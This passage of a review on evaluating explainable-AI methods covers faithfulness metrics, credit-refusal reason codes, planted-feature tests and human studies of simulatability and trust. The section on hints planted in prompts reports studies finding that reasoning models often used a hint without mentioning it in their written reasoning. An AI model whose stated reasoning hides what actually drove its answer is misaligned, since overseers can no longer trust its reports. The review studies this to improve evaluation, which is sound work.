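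In 2022, researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a method based on Shapley values. The method groups related features into factors, such as credit history, and compares the applicant with a reference profile that the lender would approve. Each profile's score is the log-odds of default, a rescaled probability that is higher for riskier applicants. The method divides the difference between the two scores among the factors and names those with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues prove that, for notices of a fixed length, this selects the same reasons as maximising one version of faithfulness correlation. A bank that uses the method therefore accepts the choices built into that measure, two of which Shanklin and colleagues examine.

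One point of dispute is the reference profile. The Wells Fargo researchers used a favourable profile in their illustration, at the 75th percentile of every feature. Shanklin and colleagues favour a profile that would only just be approved, because the notice explains why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, and because applicants should learn where they fell short. The official interpretation supports this with an example that uses the average scores of applicants at or slightly above the pass mark. The bank's method permits such a profile, so this part of the dispute has a fairly clear answer.

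The other choice, how to treat factors that act together, is harder. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short credit history and high use of available credit raise the log-odds by 4, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 on their own, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method splits the 4 evenly, giving 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice with two reasons names missed payments and inquiries. But correcting just the short credit history or just the high credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the named factors. If the lender's figure for credit use is wrong, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

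The lender could instead rank the factors by the effect of correcting each one alone. This works for the example, where the interaction is an AND, but fails for an OR. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking attributes none of the penalty to either factor.

Simple arithmetic on the same example shows that other criteria would select different notices:

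| Reasons named | Fall in log-odds if the applicant corrects both | Rise above the reference if only these two are bad |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments and inquiries | 5.5 | **5.5** |
| Short history and high credit use | 4 | 4 |
| High credit use and missed payments | **7** | 3 |

The middle column corresponds to comprehensiveness and the last to sufficiency. The notice in the bottom row would best help an applicant improve her application, but neither the Shapley ranking nor the one-factor ranking selects it. A regulator who asks which two problems would most damage an otherwise approved application would choose the top row. Shanklin and colleagues don't claim to settle the matter, but they conclude that a lender who uses the Shapley ranking still has to justify dividing joint effects in a notice meant to help people correct errors.

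### Wrong metric or different question?

Metrics can conflict because people define faithfulness differently, apply the same definition to different claims, or measure the same quantity with different errors. Shanklin and colleagues think the second reason best explains why the eight criteria differ. Their four-feature example is convincing because the criteria conflict even when every calculation is exact.

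Their case against the first reason is less convincing. Their framework covers only criteria that judge a fixed model by its outputs on chosen inputs, so all eight were bound to share that standard. It leaves out ROAR, which retrains the model. Anyone who thinks a faithful explanation must match the network's internal calculation could reject all eight.

Some conflicts come from faulty measurement. The monotonicity scores in *DocXEval*, for example, were mostly 0 and therefore uninformative. The effect of the replacement colour in Tomsett's experiment is harder to classify. A change of ranking is an error if the colour is only meant to remove information, but not if the user wants to know how the model responds to grey squares. Shanklin and colleagues accept that the choice of replacement can be either a source of measurement error or part of what the user wants to know, depending on the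 setting.

Sarpong and Commey recommend using several kinds of metric and reporting where they disagree. This is sensible, but a team shouldn't average the scores or count how many metrics each explanation wins. In the loan example, either would mix the applicant's question with the regulator's. It is better to decide first what the reader will take the explanation to mean, then give most weight to the metric that tests that claim.

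### Building cases with a known answer

Researchers can also construct a case in which they know the correct explanation. The simplest way is to generate artificial data, as Hooker and colleagues did to test ROAR. They then know which features are useful, but not which ones the model uses, because a trained model may ignore a useful feature that duplicates another.

A model with known coefficients avoids this problem. OpenXAI, a set of benchmarks from 2022, compares explanations with the coefficients of simple models such as logistic regression, where each coefficient gives the change in log-odds when a feature rises by one unit. We know what such a model computes, but explanations of it can still measure different things. Coefficients are slopes, while SHAP's contributions depend on the baseline, as in the earlier example of an applicant's debt, so they usually differ from the coefficients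 even when they are correct. SHAP could therefore score lower than the plain gradient, which returns the coefficients multiplied by a common factor.

For more complex models, a tester can plant a feature. For example, she could add a small red square to every training photograph of a dog and to none of the cats, train a network, and check whether explanations of "dog" highlight the square. The network may have learned to recognise dogs without using the square, so she can test its effect by adding it to new photographs of cats. If the answer changes from "cat" to "dog", the square caused the change, and she can score the explanations of those photographs by the share of the attribution that falls inside the square.

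This check shows that the square matters, but not how the network uses it. The network might respond to the square's colour, its edges or its contrast with the fur beside it, so a map that also highlights the fur could be faithful. Explanations of "cat" are even harder to test, because if the network labels a photograph "cat" when there is no square, no set of pixels is the right answer.

Success on simple cases also may not carry over to complex ones. Early in their project, Tomsett and colleagues tried to create ground-truth maps using rule-generated images of a kind common in tests of human visual reasoning. This worked only for very simple models, and the results did not indicate what they later found with more complex models and data. A method that fails on a model with a known answer has a fault that should worry its users, but passing such an easy test doesn't show that the method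 will work on complex models.

### Hints planted in prompts

Testers can use planted signals on language models too. Many of these models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people may read that reasoning as an explanation of the answer. To test it, the tester asks a multiple-choice question twice, adding a hint the second time, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful explanation should mention the hint. Researchers at Anthropic ran such tests in 2025 and found that reasoning models often used a hint without mentioning it.

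Here too, the model may not have used the planted signal. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so some answers would switch to C by chance. Suppose 30 of 100 answers switch to C with the hint, and 5 of 100 switch when the tester repeats the question without it. The hint then caused roughly 25 of the 30 switches, though nobody can say which. If the written reasoning mentions the hint in 10 of the 30 cases, it left out a real cause in at least 15.

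The test is better at detecting unfaithful reasoning than at confirming faithful reasoning, because an explanation that mentions the hint may still misdescribe everything else that led to the model's answer. A hint is also an unusually simple cause. It comes from outside the question and the tester can remove it with one edit, which is rarely true of the reasons behind an ordinary answer.

### Testing a metric before using it

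MetaQuantus, a framework that Hedström and colleagues published in 2023, tests a metric by changing the input or the model. Minor changes should leave the metric's results almost the same, and disruptive changes should clearly alter them. These tests detect metrics that are mostly noise and metrics that hardly respond to anything, such as infidelity in *DocXEval*. But they can't show that a metric measures the right property. For example, comprehensiveness and sufficiency could both pass and still rank the same explanations in opposite orders.

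According to Shanklin and colleagues, Chan and colleagues (2022) compared metrics by how often they favour faithful explanations over random ones. An edge detector is a harder control than random explanations because its maps look sensible even though it doesn't use the model. The lowest-first test in Tomsett's experiment would fail a check against an edge detector, since it gave the detector one of the best scores. Tomsett and colleagues recommend that people who propose a metric look for similar ways to get misleadingly good scores and compare the metric directly with older ones for the same property.

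Even when a metric passes these checks, somebody still has to interpret its scores. There is no general pass mark for faithfulness, and Dembinsky and colleagues report that the field has no standard procedure for evaluating explanations and no consensus on which metrics to use. For the OR model at (1,1), for example, the best deletion area that any ranking of the features can achieve is 0.75, which looks poor on its own. A score is easier to interpret when compared with the score of a random order and, where there are few enough features to try every order, with the best possible score.

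Rankings of methods have the same limitation. Many of the differences in rank between methods in *DocXEval* were not statistically significant, and Saifullah and colleagues advise testing on several datasets and models before choosing a method. Rankings also show only how methods compare with each other. Occlusion ranked first among 13 methods, but a lender can't conclude from this that occlusion's explanations are faithful enough to put in a refusal notice.

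## Do explanations help people predict a model or find its faults?

The metrics described so far don't involve people, so they can't show whether explanations help anyone understand a model better. A simulatability test can show this by having people study some of a model's predictions with explanations, then predict its output for new cases that have no explanations. If they do better than people who studied the same predictions without explanations, they learned something about the model from the explanations. The test can be scored without knowing the correct explanation, because the right answer to each question is the model's output.

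### Keeping the answer out of the explanation

The test cases come without explanations because an explanation can reveal the answer. LIME's display, for example, includes a predicted probability, which a participant could copy. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical method that only encodes the model's prediction. Participants who saw its output during the test would get every answer right without learning anything about how the model works. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) reports that three earlier studies made this mistake by explaining the same cases they tested people on.

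People can also do well by ignoring the explanations and giving the true answer. If a model is 90% accurate, someone who always knows the truth will predict its output 90% of the time. Hase and Bansal therefore chose cases so that the model was right on half of them and wrong on the other half. Their main test had four steps:

1. Participants studied 16 examples with the true answers and the model's predictions.
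2. They predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new cases, without looking back at the examples.
3. They studied the same 16 examples again, now with explanations.
4. They predicted the model's output for the same new cases again.

In a second kind of test, called counterfactual simulation, participants saw a case and the model's output, then predicted the output for an edited version of the case. They did this once without an explanation and once with an explanation of the original output. The explanation did not give away the answer, because the edit was as likely to change the output as to leave it the same.

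### Small gains on reviews and incomes

Hase and Bansal asked 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics to predict the outputs of two neural networks, and collected 2,166 predictions. One network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted incomes from the Adult Income data. The students used one of five kinds of explanation: LIME; Anchor, which finds a rule that almost guarantees the model's prediction; a prototype model, which matches each case to a similar known one; a series of edits that leads to a different prediction; or a combination of the other four.

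Without explanations, participants predicted the networks' outputs correctly 63% of the time for reviews and 71% for incomes. LIME raised accuracy on incomes by 11 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2 to 20), but on reviews by only 1. Prototypes raised accuracy in the counterfactual test by about 10 points (1 to 18) but did not help in the main test. Neither the other methods nor the combination of all four had a clear effect.

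Most of the intervals extend about 10 points in each direction, so the other methods may have helped too. Either of the two clear gains could also be due to chance, because the paper reports 20 comparisons and about one would pass the usual 5% threshold even if no method worked. Some of the improvement may come from practice, since participants saw the same examples and cases twice. Colin and colleagues warn that always showing the explained version last can bias the results in this way.

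In one of the failures, the network rated a review that called a film "bittersweet" as positive, then switched to negative when "teary" replaced that word and two other words changed. Only 7 of 13 responses predicted the switch. Anchor's rule was that a review containing "bittersweet" is positive, which doesn't apply to a review without the word. LIME gave all three changed words weights below 0.04, compared with a constant of 0.91 in its linear model, so a reader had no reason to think that changing them would matter.

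Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction, on a scale of 1 to 7. LIME and the combination received the highest ratings, but there was no evidence that people who rated an explanation highly predicted the model better. For reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −3 and +5 points. A team may therefore learn little about how well users understand a model by asking whether they like its explanations.

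### Wolves, leaves and foxes

Colin and colleagues ran a larger test with 1,150 people recruited online. Each person saw only one type of explanation or none, which removes the practice effect. Participants studied five photographs with the model's predictions, predicted its output for seven new ones, and repeated this twice. A control group saw heatmaps that marked eye-catching parts of the photograph without using the model. If explanations merely made people pay more attention, these heatmaps should have helped too.

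The three tasks differed in what there was to learn. One model told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. Another told apart two families of leaves that a layperson can't distinguish by shape. The last one often confused two species of fox. The table gives the share of correct predictions, averaged over the three rounds:

| Task | No explanation | Control heatmap | Best of six methods |
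|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 62% | 59% | 82% (Grad-CAM) |
| Leaves | 75% | 77% | 85% (plain gradient) |
| Foxes | 60% | 56% | 60% (plain gradient) |

The gain of 20 points for Grad-CAM is good evidence that explanations can help people find a fault. The model had learned the wrong thing, and people who saw which parts of the image it relied on were much better at predicting its mistakes. SmoothGrad and occlusion also helped significantly on this task. On the leaves task, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients helped significantly.

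None of the methods helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that a heatmap shows which part of an image a model uses, but not which feature of that part matters. This is enough when the model uses the snow, which is easy to recognise, but less helpful when it uses a fox's ears, because both species have ears and the important difference may be their shape. In support of this, they found that methods were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. But this pattern is based on only three tasks, and the model's mistakes about foxes may follow no rule that anyone could learn from 15 photographs.

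Faithfulness scores did not predict which methods would help people. Some of the methods with the best deletion scores were among the least useful, and the overall relation between faithfulness and usefulness was weak and, if anything, negative. This doesn't show that unfaithful explanations are better. To use a heatmap, a person has to notice and remember its pattern, and deletion tests don't measure how easy that is.

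### Choosing between four predictions

People often see an explanation while deciding whether to believe a model's prediction. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested this situation in 19 studies with 50 participants each. It compared Grad-CAM with three models designed to be interpretable: BagNet, which adds up evidence from small patches of an image, and ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, which compare parts of an image with parts of training images.

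In one task, participants saw a bird photograph with one prediction and its explanation, and judged whether the prediction was correct. With Grad-CAM, they accepted 72% of the correct predictions and 67% of the wrong ones. ProtoPNet users did better, accepting 73% of the correct predictions and 54% of the wrong ones. Kim and colleagues call the acceptance of wrong predictions confirmation bias, but the study had no group without explanations, so participants may have tended to say yes even without them.

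In the main task, participants saw a photograph and four explanations, each for a different unnamed class. They chose the class they thought was correct. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Method | When the model was right | When the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 71% | 26% |
| ProtoPNet | 55% | Not tested |
| BagNet | 46% | 32% |
| ProtoTree | 34% | Not tested |

With Grad-CAM, people did well when the model was right but hardly better than chance when it was wrong, which is when they most needed help. They were somewhat better at identifying which class the model had chosen, doing so 69% of the time when it was right and 54% when it was wrong. BagNet always picks the class with the strongest heatmap, so its explanations show which class it chose, but participants identified that class only 50% of the time when BagNet was right and 30% when it was wrong.

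The results for the prototype models are harder to interpret because the researchers simplified the explanations. ProtoTree users, for example, made only the last two decisions in a tree with up to ten steps. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE hid the scores these models use and did not follow their procedure for classifying an image. But people's judgements of similarity had almost no correlation with ProtoTree's (0.06), so showing more of the calculation might not have helped.

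### Planting a fault

Researchers can test fault-finding directly by training a model with a known defect and checking whether explanations reveal it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted several defects in image classifiers. In one dataset, every bird appeared against the sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The model trained on it was 97% accurate on pictures of sky and bamboo without animals, so it had learned the backgrounds.

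The attribution methods generally detected this defect by highlighting the background, but they did not detect wrong labels in the training data. When the researchers swapped the labels of 10% of the training images, the heatmaps for those images looked much like the ones from a model trained on the correct labels, with similarity scores of 0.73 to 0.99. This is understandable, since a heatmap can mark the dog whether the model classifies it as a dog or a bird.

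The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier. Participants saw photographs, predictions and heatmaps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. When the heatmaps were made with the plain gradient or SmoothGrad, the median rating was 4 for a sound model and 2 for one that relied on the photographs' backgrounds. Most participants noticed that the heatmaps highlighted something unexpected, though some still recommended the faulty model. With integrated gradients, the median was 3 for both models.

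Participants rejected the model trained on wrong labels more firmly, with medians of 1 or 2, but mainly because its predictions were wrong. They also relied on predictions to spot scrambled weights and unfamiliar breeds. Anyone who knows dogs can tell when a model names the wrong breed, and Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that people might use explanations more in a field they know less about.

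### When nobody knows what to look for

Once a heatmap highlights an image's background, an engineer can easily suspect that the model relies on it, but a fault is harder to find when it doesn't appear in the cases the engineer examines. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, give the example of a model that diagnoses knee arthritis from a hospital's tag on the X-ray. If the engineer makes heatmaps only for X-rays without a tag, the heatmaps can't highlight it.

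The researchers planted three signals in models that estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded knee arthritis or identified dog breeds: a small text tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. To confirm that a model relied on a signal, they added the signal to images the model had assigned to other classes. They counted a model as faulty if more than 85% of the images switched to the class associated with the signal, and as sound if fewer than 10% switched for every signal. This test queries the model directly and needs no explanation method.

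When an engineer knows about the tag and explains an image that contains it, attribution methods generally highlight the tag, but they also highlight it when the model ignores it. An engineer who sees the tag highlighted therefore can't conclude that the model uses it. For the plain gradient on bone age, the heatmaps' similarity to a map marking only the tag was 0.65 for the faulty model and 0.56 for the sound one. On dog breeds, the sound model's score was higher, at 0.76 against 0.71. None of the methods reliably detected the blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was there.

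Two hundred people then rated whether they would recommend a sound or a faulty dog-breed model, again from 1 to 5. The researchers warned some of them about possible spurious signals. Besides SmoothGrad, they tested TCAV, which measures how much a concept that the user has named, such as stripes, affects a prediction, and a method that lists the most influential training images. The table shows median ratings:

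| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method was effective without a warning, and that only TCAV users rejected the faulty model when warned. This is a fair conclusion about deployment decisions, since a rating of 3 is not a rejection. But people who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV without a warning rated the faulty model a point lower than the sound one, while people with no explanation rated the two the same. The explanations seem to have raised some doubt, which could be useful if it led an engineer to investigate.

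*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more favourable conclusion, that some post-hoc explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations. It proposes a score for comparing different types of explanation on this task. A good score would show that explanations contain evidence of the fault, but an engineer would still have to recognise that evidence.

### Why running the model can beat reading an attribution

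People cannot answer some questions about a model from its attributions, however carefully they read them. The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues, mentioned earlier, shows this for methods, such as SHAP and integrated gradients, that are complete (the attributions add up to the change from the baseline output) and linear (when models are added together, so are their attributions).

Pick any attribution $\phi$ for feature $j$, and any function $g$ describing how the output should respond to that feature near the input $x$. If the class of models is rich enough, it contains a model $f$ with exactly that attribution and exactly that behaviour:

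$$\Phi_j(f, x) = \phi \qquad \text{and} \qquad f(x') = g(x'_j) \;\text{ whenever }\; |x'_j - x_j| \le \delta_j$$

Here $\Phi_j$ is the method's attribution for feature $j$, and $\delta_j$ sets how far the neighbourhood extends. The attribution depends on the baseline as well as the input, so changing the model outside the neighbourhood can produce any attribution without affecting the model's behaviour inside it.

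For example, suppose a lender's model uses only income. The baseline is £20,000 and the applicant earns £30,000.

| Income | Approval score, model A | Approval score, model B |
|---|---|---|
| £20,000 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| £29,000 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| £30,000 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| £31,000 | 0.61 | 0.59 |

Income has an attribution of 0.60 − 0.40 = +0.20 in both models, but a small raise would help the applicant under A and hurt her under B. Any rule that uses only the attribution must predict "a raise helps" with the same probability $p$ for both models. It is then right with probability $p$ for A and $1-p$ for B, which on average is no better than chance. Running the model once at £31,000 shows whether the raise helps.

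Direct queries do better because they measure the behaviour in question instead of a summary that also depends on the baseline. But each query answers only one question about one applicant, and finding out how 20 features act together can take a great many queries. Queries on unrealistic inputs can also mislead, as in the deletion tests.

The theorem leaves several uses of attributions open. From an attribution of +0.20, the applicant can correctly learn how much her income raised her score compared with the baseline. If the lender's model is known to be linear, the attribution also gives the slope, 0.20 divided by £10,000. The theorem doesn't cover methods that are not complete, such as the plain gradient, and it doesn't rule out learning from complete methods. Integrated gradients is complete and linear, and it helped people predict the leaf classifier.

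*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. It recommends attributing the output to groups of features instead. It also criticises Bilodeau and colleagues for not clearly suggesting what to do next, though they do recommend querying the model.

### Scoring an explanation by what it predicts

Attributions can also suggest which queries to run. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from the HIVE researchers, describes a system called FAX that works this way. A language model uses SHAP and other tools to draft an explanation in ordinary language, splits the draft into separate claims and tests the doubtful ones on the model being explained. Suppose the draft claims that a game-playing model made a stone pickaxe to get iron. FAX can remove the iron from the game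 and run the model again. If the model still makes the pickaxe, that is evidence against the claim, and FAX removes or rewrites the claim.

The researchers also built a benchmark, CRAFTER-XAI-Bench, from a game similar to Minecraft. They trained one model to find diamonds, one to hoard items and one to avoid attacking monsters. The benchmark has 41 questions about how these models behave in particular situations. For each answer, a second language model, the evaluator, writes five predictions of the form "if the situation changed in this way, the model would do that". The benchmark then makes each change and runs the game-playing model. The score is the share of predictions that come true.

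FAX scored 0.46, and the best alternative, a display of raw outputs from explanation tools, scored 0.20. A language model without tools scored 0.14, although its answers scored almost perfectly on fluency. To check whether FAX gained just from revising its drafts, the researchers replaced its tests of the draft's claims with an instruction to reflect on the draft. In a separate scoring run, this version scored 0.18, the same as the unrevised drafts, while FAX scored 0.40.

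FAX has an advantage on this benchmark because both test claims by editing the game. Predictions based on an explanation that reports the result of one edit are easier than those based on an explanation that describes a broad strategy. The researchers acknowledge this problem and suggest also testing every explanation on the same fixed set of situations.

They also tested FAX on tabular data, including credit and medical records, where a random explanation should score about 0.5. The language model without tools scored 0.74 and FAX scored 0.70. The language model could use prior knowledge, such as the link between high glucose and diabetes, without examining the classifier. When the researchers retrained each classifier without its most important feature, the language model's score fell to 0.60 or 0.68 (the paper gives both), while FAX's stayed at about 0.70. Hase and Bansal faced the same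 problem with people who could guess the true answer.

An automated evaluator can run far more tests than a team could run with people. Its predictions are checked against what the model does, but they depend on how the evaluator interprets the explanation. With a smaller evaluator, FAX scored only 0.28, though it still ranked first. Kim, Mun and colleagues did not test whether people could make the same predictions, so their results don't show that FAX's explanations improve anyone's understanding.

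An evaluator might also predict well without using the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns of this in its subtitle, "LLM Simulators Can Bypass Explanations". Researchers can partly check for this by adapting the control group from the human experiments and having the evaluator predict the same cases with and without the explanation. Only the difference between the two results counts in the explanation's favour.

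## Do explanations make people trust a model more?

Researchers can check whether someone predicts a model's output correctly, but trust is an attitude, so they usually have to ask people about it. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI measure it with questionnaires.

### What a trust score measures

The shortest questionnaire described in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) has two questions: do you trust the machine's outputs, and are you prepared to rely on them? The second question measures only whether people say they would rely on the outputs, not whether they do.

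Longer questionnaires ask people to rate a series of statements. Researchers then add up the ratings, first reversing those for statements that express distrust. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) used such a questionnaire to study a tool for Bayesian optimisation, a search method that chooses which settings to try next. After the researchers added explanations in the form of rules, the average total rose from 56.4 to 59.9, a little less than half a standard deviation.

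The total combines several measures. On five-point scales, direct trust in the tool rose from 2.8 to 3.2, and familiarity with it rose from 2.0 to 2.4. Participants may have felt more familiar with the tool simply because they had used it for longer, so the explanations may not have caused the whole increase in the total.

Researchers also adapt questionnaires written for other machines, such as a well-known scale by Jian and colleagues about trust in automation. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* warns that rewording the scale's statements for AI can change what they measure, and that researchers rarely check whether it has. When the paper's validation work began, nobody had validated a trust questionnaire for AI.

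Even a perfect questionnaire wouldn't measure whether people ought to trust the model. Suppose people rate their trust in a sound lending model and a faulty one at 3 out of 5 each. If explanations raise both ratings to 4, trust has increased, but the faulty model has become more dangerous. Explanations that lower only the faulty model's rating, to 2, reduce average trust but help people tell the models apart. Researchers can distinguish these outcomes only if they already know the quality of each model.

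### A weak average association

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, did a meta-analysis of 90 studies, chosen from 1,305 records found in a literature search. The pooled correlation between explainability and trust was positive but small (0.196 in the paper's table, 0.194 in its text). Atf and Lewis call this "moderate" in one place and "weak" in another. "Weak" seems fairer, since a correlation of this size accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. If all the studies had been experiments comparing two equal groups, it would mean that average trust was about 0.4 standard deviations higher in the group given explanations.

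The results also varied a great deal. Atf and Lewis report an I² of 78%, meaning that about 78% of the variation reflects real differences between the studies rather than sampling error. The pooled figure is therefore a poor guide to how explanations will affect trust in any particular system.

The pooled figure is also weak evidence that explanations cause trust, because it shows only that explainability and trust tend to go together. Atf and Lewis conclude that explainability contributes to trust, which may be true, but they don't separate experiments from correlational studies. In an experiment that randomly assigns people to see explanations, a difference in trust can be attributed to the explanations. In a survey, people who already trust a system may rate it as easier to understand, or a well-designed product may get high ratings for both trust and ease of understanding. Atf and Lewis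 also describe 30 of the 90 studies as qualitative, and it is unclear how these could supply a correlation.

### When people understand a biased model

In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) used a model they knew was biased. It was trained on census data to recommend loans, with sex as a feature, and it approved 24% of the men in a test set but 1.4% of the women. The researchers showed its decisions to 438 people recruited online, most of whom knew little about machine learning.

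Each participant saw seven scenarios with one of six displays. One scenario compared a man and a woman who differed in no other feature but received different decisions. Participants answered comprehension questions about what the model had decided, which feature mattered most and which features pushed the decision towards yes or no. The trust questions included whether they would trust the model to decide on a loan for themselves and for other people. Others asked whether the model was fair and whether it used potentially discriminating factors.

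Two of the displays were different drawings of SHAP values, and ELI5 is a table of feature contributions. Ceteris-paribus profiles are charts that show how the output changes when one feature changes and the others stay fixed. The table gives average scores, which are on a different scale in each column:

| Display | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
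| SHAP waterfall plot | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force plot | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris-paribus profiles | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

Across participants, comprehension and trust had a correlation of −0.28, so people who understood the model better tended to trust it less. This is the right result for a model that treats men and women so differently. A lender that chose a display by its trust score would pick the ceteris-paribus profiles, which had the second-lowest comprehension and made the bias least noticeable. (The comparison is a little hard on these profiles, because one question asked for the most important feature, which they are not designed to show.)

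The correlation is modest, accounting for about 8% of the variation in trust. It seems to arise because people who understood the model noticed its bias. Each extra point of comprehension went with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each extra point of perceived bias went with 2.35 fewer points of trust. Once the analysis took perceived bias into account, comprehension had no clear relation to trust. However, the questions about bias and trust overlap, since anyone who says a model is unfair will probably say they don't trust it to decide on loans.

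Participants also trusted the model more when they expected it to give them a loan or to rightly refuse them one. The difference was 1.26 standard deviations, much larger than the effect of any change to the displays. Kaufman and colleagues didn't manipulate these expectations, and people who already trust a model may be more willing to accept its refusals. Even so, a company that measures trust only among customers it has approved will probably overestimate trust among all applicants.

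### Changing the display or the model

Kaufman and colleagues followed this with three experiments on 380 more people, reusing the earlier results for the ceteris-paribus profiles as one of the comparison groups. The table shows the effects in standard deviations:

| Change | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add explicit figures to the ceteris-paribus profiles | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
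| Replace the biased model with a fairer one | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| Keep the biased model but make its bias less noticeable | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

The first experiment is good evidence that a clearer display can reduce trust in a biased model. In the second experiment, the researchers trained a new model to approve similar shares of men and women, and of older and younger people. The new model was slightly less accurate (0.790 compared with 0.814), but people trusted it more, as they should if they care about fairness.

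The third experiment manipulated perceived bias without changing the model. Both groups saw a display that combined features of the earlier ones. The researchers simplified it for one group by removing the axes, and for the other they added ceteris-paribus charts that appeared when participants hovered over a feature. People with the extra charts perceived less bias and trusted the model more, although it was just as biased. On a questionnaire, this increase in trust would look much like the justified increase for the fairer model.

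The two displays differed in several ways, so perceived bias may not fully explain the change. The extra charts could also have made the model seem more thorough. Whatever the reason, a designer can raise trust in a biased model without improving the model.

These experiments don't show that better understanding raises trust in a fair model, because nobody saw the fair model in a confusing display for comparison. Some participants also thought the fair model was discriminatory just because its features included sex and age. So lower trust can come from misunderstanding a model as well as from noticing a real fault.

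### Adding a written explanation to a plot

Language models can now write explanations to accompany plots. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) tested this with 128 people recruited online and seven displays, including SHAP and LIME plots and a heatmap of a circuit board. Participants rated every display twice, once alone and once with a text written by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and half of them saw the displays alone first. They rated, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that they understood how the model worked and that they trusted its prediction.

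With the text, perceived understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96 and perceived trust from 3.76 to 4.01. Both rose for all seven displays, and the gains were larger among people who used explanation tools less often. An earlier run with 63 people and texts from an older model, GPT-4o, had similar results.

Truss and colleagues linked nearly all of the gain in trust to a gain in perceived understanding, but they did not test whether participants actually understood the models or the plots any better. They acknowledge that a logical-sounding text could create an illusion of understanding. Kaufman and colleagues, who measured both perceived and actual understanding of a model, found a correlation of only 0.33 between the two.

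Many participants may have felt that they understood the model better because an explanation was there, or after reading only part of it. Perceived understanding rose most for the circuit board, by 0.53 points. The text beside it was about 200 words long, but half the participants spent less than 15 seconds on the page, including the time they took to answer, and few people can read that fast. In the earlier run, however, people spent about twice as long on pages with text, so not everyone skipped it.

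The gain in trust is also less certain than the gain in perceived understanding. Participants saw both versions of each display and could have guessed that the text was supposed to help, so Truss and colleagues also compared only the first seven ratings from each person, made before anyone had seen both versions. Perceived understanding was still 0.35 points higher with the text, but trust was only 0.10 points higher (95% confidence interval −0.13 to 0.32). That interval is compatible with no effect and with the full effect of 0.26.

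The researchers had also instructed GPT-5.6 Sol to end each text with how the display helps real users, and to mention improvements in accuracy where it could. The circuit-board text, for example, reported that heatmaps had raised human inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. Leaving out the two displays whose texts contained favourable figures like this reduced the gain in trust only slightly, to 0.21 points. But the other texts were also supposed to end with a practical benefit, and reading about a benefit might raise trust whether the model is good or bad. The experiment didn't compare sound models with faulty ones, so it can't show whether the texts helped people decide which predictions to trust.

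### Trusting a model that experts would reject

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested what happens when an explanation leaves out the features people would object to. They first asked 47 law students which features a model should and should not use to predict whether a defendant is too risky to release on bail. The students most wanted the model to ignore race and gender, and to consider previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court.

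The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but neither of the two features the students wanted. It was simple enough to read directly, so they could check what people thought of it when they saw how it worked. Forty-one of the students saw either the model itself or one of three explanations of it, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it:

| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail and court record | Would deploy |
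|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Included | Left out | 9.1% |
| First explanation | Included | Included | 10% |
| Second explanation | Left out | Left out | 70% |
| Third explanation | Left out | Included | 88% |

Each group had only about ten people, so one person's answer could change a figure by roughly 10 percentage points. The difference between 70% and 88% may be due to chance, but the gap between these two groups and the others is probably too large to be chance.

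All three explanations reproduced more than 97% of the model's predictions on held-out cases. A team that tested them only by comparing their outputs with the model's would have approved all three, although two left out the features that most troubled the students. Anyone who controls an explanation may be able to manipulate its output, so an explanation from someone with a stake in the decision needs independent checking.

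The law students' answers were reasonable given what they saw. Their written reasons show that they mostly looked for race and gender, and rejected the model when they found them. They had this objection in mind before they saw any explanation, which may be why the explanations affected their willingness to deploy the model so strongly, whereas rearranged feature names had no clear effect in Kaur and colleagues' survey.

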